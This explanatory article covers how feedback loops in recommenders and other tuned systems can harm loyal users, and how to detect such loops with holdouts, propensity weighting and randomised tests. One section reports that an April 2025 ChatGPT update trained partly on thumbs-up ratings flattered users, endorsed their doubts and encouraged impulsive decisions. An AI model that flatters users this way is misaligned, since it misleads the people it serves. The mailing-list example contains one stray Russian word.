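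Weighting can't correct for differences in response rate within a group. Suppose that 60 of 100 long-standing users are content and 40 are fed up. If 30% of the content users and 10% of the fed-up ones answer the survey, the company gets 18 good ratings and four bad ones. It would conclude that 82% of its long-standing users are content, when the true figure is 60%. Counting each of those 22 answers several times, to make up for a low response rate among long-standing users, would still give 82%. The survey also gets no answers from people who have already left.

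The survey also covers only what the system showed. TikTok's version, described in *USM* (2024), adjusts for this and for who responds. After its launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. *USM* lists random answers, from people who tap anything to dismiss the question, as an unsolved problem. Meta likewise says it has more work to do on bias in how it samples and delivers its survey, and on serving people with little history on the site.

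The companies evidently know how long their respondents have been users, since their systems correct for it, but their published findings don't show whether long-standing users are more or less satisfied than new ones.

### Varied listening and staying on Spotify

Logs cover every user, not just those who answer a survey, and can follow the same people for years. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used logs to study whether people with varied tastes in music stay on the service longer.

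They represented each song by a list of 40 numbers, worked out from more than 850 million playlists so that songs people put together get similar lists. Averaging the lists of everything a person played gives the centre of that person's taste. The score is then

score = average, over all plays, of cos(song, centre),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Someone who plays a single style scores close to 1. Someone who divides their listening equally between two unrelated styles scores 0.71, and with four such styles the score is 0.5. A high score therefore means narrow listening.

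Anderson and colleagues calculated this for tens of millions of paying subscribers in July 2018 and checked who was still active a year later. They grouped subscribers by the number of songs played, so that varied listeners wouldn't look loyal just because they listened more. The table gives churn in percentage points above or below the average for all subscribers.

| Activity in July 2018 | Narrow listeners | Varied listeners |
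|---|---|---|
| Least active | +30 | +5 |
| Highly active | +3 | −7 |

At every level of activity, listeners with narrow tastes were more likely to leave. Among the more active listeners, staying was more closely related to variety than to activity. This is one of the few large results on heavy users, and it suggests that a company shouldn't assume they will stay just because they listen a lot.

In the logs, people's listening was also almost always less varied when it came from radio, charts and algorithmic or editorial playlists than when they chose the music themselves. Those whose tastes broadened over the year had moved towards their own playlists and away from recommended music. Anderson and colleagues raise the possibility that recommendations narrow people's tastes and that narrower tastes make them leave, but say they haven't shown either step to be causal.

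They point out that keen music lovers could be more likely both to listen widely and to stay. That alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table. Suppose 10% of enthusiasts and 30% of casual listeners leave each year, however varied their listening is. If three quarters of varied listeners are enthusiasts, 15% of them will leave. If only a quarter of narrow listeners are enthusiasts, 25% of them will leave. This ten-point gap matches the one among highly active subscribers, yet broadening a casual listener's playlists wouldn't make that person more likely to stay. Grouping people by the number of songs they play doesn't solve this, because a casual listener may leave music on all day in the background.

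Cause and effect could also be reversed. A subscriber who is losing interest in the service may fall back on a few old favourites for some months before cancelling. People may turn to recommended music when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. Recommended listening would then look narrow even if the recommendations had not narrowed anyone's taste.

People's variety scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 from one month to the next and 0.56 after a year. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that variety is a lasting trait, which leaves less room for a recommender to change it within a year. Their churn analysis grouped people by variety and activity, not by how much they relied on recommendations, so it doesn't show that people who followed recommendations were the ones who left.

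A randomised experiment measured how people responded to recommendations, but not whether they stayed. Ranking by relevance worked for both narrow and broad listeners, and mattered much more to the narrow ones. Giving narrow listeners more variety in order to keep them would probably reduce their listening right away, and the logs can't show whether the company would gain anything later.

### When users' own ratings mislead

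Tuning a system to users' ratings can also go wrong, even though a rating is a more deliberate signal than a click. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, using training that now also rewarded the kinds of answers users gave a thumbs-up. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company thinks several changes together caused this by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the company's formal checks measured flattery, and it went ahead. It finished the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

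In an earlier note, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys hearing that a bad plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up before finding out how the plan turns out. Repeated training on such ratings could create a positive feedback loop in which flattery wins approval and the model learns to flatter more. However, OpenAI's account covers only one update, which lasted a few days, and doesn't report whether anyone stopped using ChatGPT because of it.

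## How to detect a loop that is harming users

A company's routine tests can miss a feedback loop if none of them measure it, just as OpenAI's checks missed the flattery. A loop can even make the usual metrics look better. To find a harmful one, a company has to learn whether its system is altering the data it trains on, what users would have done without the loop, and whether the difference hurts them. The harm may take months to appear and may affect only loyal users.

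### Is the system changing its own data?

An engineer can start by asking whether the people who supply the data also see the predictions. This is the first step of a checklist in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021), which illustrates it with a simulated website that estimates house prices. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, some settle on a price close to it, and the site trains its next model on that price. Under many settings, the model's measured accuracy rose towards a perfect score because its predictions had influenced the sale prices, although it had learned nothing new about houses.

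The next step is to estimate the usage, p, which is the share of people who rely on the prediction, and s, which measures how widely their decisions scatter around it relative to the model's own error. If everyone relies on the prediction (p = 1), each complete turnover of the data multiplies the model's average squared error by about s. With s at 0.5, four turnovers cut that error to about 6% of its starting value.

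Khritankov considers a loop possible when p is above 0.5 and s is below 1. These limits are only a rough guide, because the limit on s varies with the type of model. With p at 0.75, one type approached a perfect score only if s was below 1.25, and another only if s was below 0.5. The limits are also hard to apply to a feed. On a music service, p could be the share of plays that start from a recommendation, but s has no obvious equivalent, because it measures how close a number is to a prediction, and a click isn't a number.

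Khritankov suggests regularly retraining a simple model on the incoming data once the system is live. The model's accuracy shouldn't keep improving by itself, so a steady improvement may mean that users are conforming to the predictions or that the least predictable users have left.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, work out where such a process can end. They represent each round of predicting, collecting data and retraining as

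f(t+1) = D(f(t)),

where f(t) is the distribution of the data at step t and D is everything the system does to it in one round. Applied to the model's errors, the theory identifies two extremes. The errors may all collapse to zero, or they may spread out without limit. An engineer can tell which is happening from ψ, the height of the error distribution at zero. It grows without limit in the first case and falls to zero in the second.

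In simulations by Veprikov and colleagues, the errors collapsed when everyone followed the predictions exactly and spread when everyone followed them very loosely (s = 3). When only a tenth of people used the predictions, the errors hardly changed. In theory, ψ should change by a constant factor per step if the updating procedure stays the same, so a company could forecast the loop from a short record. The simulations only partly confirmed this, since some runs switched from one rate to another. They used two artificial datasets and simple linear models, so nobody knows how well the method would work on clicks.

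None of this proves that the system caused the change, because data also shift with seasons and fashions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to isolate the system's influence by temporarily replacing its predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, a shop could sort its customers into bands by age, treat alternate bands as "keen" whatever the model predicts, and swap the labels every fortnight. If the label creates keen customers, their numbers should rise in whichever bands carry it. A seasonal trend wouldn't follow the swaps. A statistical test compares the changes in the two sets of bands, and a result that would be very unlikely by chance indicates a loop.

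In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the method found strong loops almost every time but often missed weak ones, especially if the labels swapped too soon. In real records of water quality and loan applications, to which the researchers had added artificial loops, it found nearly all but the weakest. When there was no loop, it raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The upper figure is far above the 1% expected from its significance threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a company that ran the test every month could expect about one false alarm a year.

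The method failed completely on credit-card records in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Unsubscribes can be just as rare, so the method is better suited to opens and clicks. It also works only while the loop is still changing, so it would miss one that has reached a steady state. To use it, the company must deliberately treat some customers wrongly. Gower-Winter and colleagues haven't tested the method on a live service.

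They also tested two standard alarms for changes in data. One goes off only when a model's errors increase, and it missed every loop. The other monitors the data directly. It found most loops when the model in use was feeding them, but it couldn't distinguish them from outside changes. A team that monitors only prediction errors could therefore miss a loop that makes its predictions more accurate.

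### What would have happened without the system?

The most direct way to detect a harmful loop is to show some users randomly chosen items. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) defines the effect of feedback as the difference in performance between two copies of a recommender, one trained on responses to its own recommendations and the other on responses to random items. Both copies are easy to run in a simulation. A company could approximate the second by showing random items in a small share of its traffic and training on the responses, though users would see some poor recommendations and the copy would have less data.

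Showing users random items stops the system from choosing what they see, but seeing those items can still change their interests. In simulations by Khritankov and Pilkevich, this effect was enough to make interests drift slowly. Random exposure therefore doesn't show what people would have liked if left alone.

A cheaper approach is to add a little randomness to ordinary recommendations and record the probability of each choice. Suppose a service shows a documentary to 90% of 1,000 fans, half of whom click when they see it, and to 10% of 1,000 other users, a tenth of whom click. The log contains 900 showings to fans with 450 clicks and 100 showings to others with 10 clicks, a click rate of 46%. To correct this, an analyst divides each showing and each click by the probability of that showing:

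(450/0.9 + 10/0.1) / (900/0.9 + 100/0.1) = 600/2,000 = 30%.

That is the rate the service would have seen if it had shown the documentary to everyone. Without the recorded probabilities, a team might take the 46% as a sign of the film's appeal and promote it more widely.

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Netflix built on this principle. The system uses the recorded probabilities to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed its next choice instead. If an item gets 12 clicks per 100 showings and its replacement would get 11, the item adds only one click per 100 showings. An item whose clicks keep rising while this added value stays flat may just be getting a better position, as happens in an outcome loop.

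Guo and colleagues checked their estimates against 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows of titles from its home page. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. In another case, the added value of one title dropped suddenly while that of similar titles held steady. Engineers traced the drop to a fault in how a model was assigning positive responses to the title. Such a fault could reinforce itself, because a model that assigns too few positive responses to a title will tend to show it less.

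The A/B tests are good evidence that the method can measure what an item contributes to engagement. They don't show whether it can detect users becoming less satisfied or leaving, and Guo and colleagues don't break down results by how long people have been users. The estimates also become unreliable when a probability is tiny, because a single click may count as thousands. For the home-page rows, the team sets a minimum probability of 0.0001 and requires at least 100 observations per row.

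*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes a fuller log. For each item a user saw, the company also records another item the system could have shown instead, and how likely each was relative to the other. An analyst can then estimate the effect of, say, angrier posts, even if unknown traits influence both what people like and which pair of items they might get. A company can often build such a log by rerunning its algorithm with the settings it had at the time. But the estimates cover only items that had a real chance of appearing. If the system never considers showing a user jazz, an analyst can't use the log to estimate whether that user would have liked it.

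Krauth and colleagues also use the probabilities to correct the recommender itself. When their system retrains, it gives extra weight to responses to items it had been unlikely to recommend, given its estimates about the user at the time. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, this reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings by 9%, from 2.00 to 1.82. The best earlier correction reduced it to 1.90.

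The correction assumes that each item has some chance of reaching each user at some point, and that recommending something to one person doesn't affect anyone else's rating. The basic version assumes that a user would respond to an item in the same way at any time. This version can therefore repair a distorted record of fixed tastes, but not a loop that changes those tastes. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding a model of how tastes change, but they tested the method only in simulations.

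Their results also suggest that a common warning sign, growing similarity between different users' recommendations, is weak evidence of a loop unless the company has something to compare it with. In one simulated service, feedback made users' recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced this effect. In another, recommendations became even more alike when the system learned from random items.

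### Is the harm delayed?

A holdout group is the most reliable check for slow harm. The company should set it up before the tuning starts, add a random share of new users as they join, and compare how many people in each group are still active after three, six and twelve months. The company can then use Google's post-period method to measure how much of any difference comes from what people have learned.

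A company needs large groups to detect small differences in retention. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly retention from 80% to 79%, it needs about 25,500 people in each group. To measure the effect on loyal users separately, it needs enough loyal users in each group, which may mean a much larger holdout. The comparison can also weaken over time. If the holdout group's fixed version still uses a model that trains on everybody's clicks, the loop will affect that group too.

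Few teams can wait that long, so they use early behaviour as a stand-in for retention. The choice of measure can reverse the answer. In the Pinterest study of downstream rewards mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues measured the same behaviour in two ways. One compared the day's activity with the user's own history. The other took account of how many Pins the person had seen:

adjusted signal = actions today / Pins seen today − the user's usual rate over the previous two weeks.

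Suppose someone usually sees 100 Pins and clicks on five. One day they see 300 and click on nine. Clicks have nearly doubled, but the click rate has dropped from 5% to 3%. More clicks were associated with a higher chance of returning to regular use, while a higher click rate was associated with a lower chance. The same reversal occurred for using more parts of the app, but not for saves or deep exploration.

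Some of the reversal may come from how the rates are calculated. People who are about to become regular users may browse more Pins, which lowers any rate per Pin. That can't be the whole explanation, because saves were also divided by the number of Pins seen and remained a good sign.

The signals are also weak predictors. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, the model correctly identified the regular user 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was trained on data from people who had barely been using Pinterest, so it may not detect when a loyal user is about to leave. A behaviour that predicts retention also need not cause it. Wang and colleagues found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, but keen users would have longer sessions and come back sooner anyway.

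Before a company relies on a stand-in for retention, it should look at past experiments that measured both. If changes that raised one usually raised the other, for both loyal and new users, the stand-in is probably safe to use for similar changes. It may still stop predicting retention once the system tunes for it, as happened among less regular users when Pinterest first penalized quickly abandoned Pins.

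### Are loyal users the ones affected?

In Ma's model, a change passes its test and then drives out the best-served users. The obvious remedy is to split the test results by tenure and activity. The company should group users by their activity before the change. If it uses their activity during the test, heavy users who react badly and visit less will be counted as light users, and the remaining heavy users will look content.

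Even a careful split describes only the people who have stayed. To include those who left, a company can follow everyone who joined in the same month (an arrival cohort) and count each person as zero after they leave.

Suppose 1,000 people join a mailing list. Half of them open 50% of the emails and the other half open 10%, so the open rate is 30%. Three years later the второй half has left, and the keen readers have grown tired and open only 45%. The open rate among remaining members has risen from 30% to 45%, even though opens per email have fallen from 30 to 22.5 for every 100 people who joined. Dividing opens by everyone who joined shows this decline, and tracking the keen half separately shows that those readers lost interest too.

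Short tests also give frequent users too much weight. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 users who visit every day and 100 who have a 50% chance of visiting on any day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, and two thirds of them would be daily visitors, who make up only half of all users. Under fairly general conditions, doubling the length of a test only halves the resulting error. Even a two-week test has only about a one-in-four chance of including someone with a 2% chance of visiting each day.

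The Microsoft researchers correct for this by leaving out one day of data at a time and measuring how much the result depends on the length of the test. In a simulated two-week test, the usual estimate was about 7% too high and the corrected one was off by less than 1%. When the effect of the change also wore off with use, the usual estimate was off by 11% and the corrected one by 4%.

This correction isn't suitable for studying churn because it assumes that the change has no effect on how often people visit. An average can hide losses among loyal users, even though heavy-user bias gives their reactions more weight in a short test.

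*Dynamics of Retail Advertising* (Simester, Hu and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised field experiment in which advertising affected later sales as well as immediate ones. For the firm's best customers, the long-run outcome may have been negative, partly because some people bought sooner what they would have bought later anyway. A fall in later sales therefore does not prove that the advertising annoyed anybody. Unless the company counts all purchases over a long period, it will credit the advertising with sales that were only brought forward.

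### Why a company may have no data on its best customers

A company that always mails its best customers can't learn from its records what would happen if it mailed them less. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis, 2006) describes this problem at a mail-order firm. Such firms usually sent each catalogue to the customers most likely to order from it, without considering the effect on later orders. The paper's model chooses mailings to maximise long-run profit, but it needs past cases in which some customers got a catalogue and similar customers didn't.

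On average, the firm mailed 59% of its customers each time. For some of the most valuable customers the figure was 93%, and for some of the least valuable it was 9%. If each decision were independent, about one in 15 customers mailed at the average rate would miss three catalogues in a row, compared with about one in 2,900 of those mailed at the 93% rate. The firm could estimate what happens when a top customer misses one catalogue, but it would have almost no evidence about the effect of mailing such a customer less often for a whole season.

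Some of the variation in the firm's records came from its regular randomised tests, which are ideal for this purpose. The rest came from changes in its staff and mailing rules, which may have coincided with other changes that affected sales. Simester and colleagues recommend using their model only for customers whose past mailings varied enough. That is sensible, but it may leave the best customers under the old rule. The researchers also note that many firms kept no complete record of whom they had mailed.

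Grouping customers by their chance of ordering next time creates another problem, because a newcomer and a customer of ten years can fall into the same group even though a mailing may have very different long-term effects on them. An email system that uses only the predicted chance of an open will treat them alike.

A company can test for a harmful loop by choosing some of its best customers at random and sending them fewer emails for several months. Occasionally skipping one email wouldn't be enough, because that would show only how people react to a single gap. The company loses some immediate sales during the test, which is probably why a system tuned for those sales would never run such a test by itself.

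### An email tuner whose open rate is rising

A hypothetical shop sends one email a week to 100,000 people, who open 20,000 of them. It then lets software decide how many emails each person gets. A year later, 80,000 of those people are still on the list, and they open 26,000 of the 100,000 emails the software sends them each week. The open rate has risen from 20% to 26%.

The shop should first check its logs, which costs almost nothing. It should follow only the original 100,000 people, count those who have left as opening zero emails, and exclude opens that mail programs register automatically. Suppose 20,000 different people opened an email in a typical week at the start, and only 17,000 do now. Fewer people are opening more emails each, which is a reason to look further but not proof of harm, since the software may have found people who really want more email.

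The next step is to compare these results with those of a holdout group. Suppose the shop kept another 5,000 randomly chosen people on one email a week. Their open rate is 21%, and 86% of them are still on the list, compared with 80% of the others. The software has therefore caused most of the rise in the open rate, but it has also caused some people to leave the list. If the open rate had risen just as much in the holdout group, something else would have caused the rise, perhaps better products. A shop without a holdout group has to start one now and wait for results before it can make this comparison.

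The software may have changed behaviour without any loop, so the third check uses a small push to test for one. The shop sends 10,000 random readers one extra email a week for four weeks, then hands them back to the software. It compares them with 10,000 others who didn't get the extra emails. If the software goes on to send the first group 0.3 more emails a week than the second, then 0.1, then none, the effect of the push is fading. If the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5, the extra emails are leading to still more emails, and the loop is positive. This check works only for loops that run through each person's own record. If the software learns mainly from everyone's pooled data, the shop would have to train separate copies on separate groups.

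The last check takes the longest and covers loyal readers, defined as people who had been on the list for two years and opened at least half of their emails in the three months before the software took over. The shop limits a random 5,000 of them to one email a week and leaves another 5,000 to the software. After six months, the shop compares the two groups on how many people are still on the list, how many still open any emails, what they have bought through any channel, and how satisfied they say they are in a short survey.

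Suppose 93.5% of the limited group are still on the list, compared with 91% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the software is driving away loyal readers. With only 500 people in each group, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 5.8 points, and the shop couldn't tell whether the software was driving readers away. The shop should call a loop harmless only if the results rule out a loss large enough to matter.

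| Check | No loop | Harmless loop | Harmful loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rate in the holdout group | Rises by any amount | Rises less than under the software | Rises less than under the software |
| Extra emails after the push | Fade away | Grow | Grow |
| Loyal readers who get fewer emails | Any result | Are no better off | Stay longer or are more satisfied |

If the push fades but loyal readers still do better with fewer emails, the shop is sending them too many, but there is no loop, and a lower limit should be enough to fix the problem. If the push grows instead, the shop also needs to stop the software from responding to every extra open by sending more emails.
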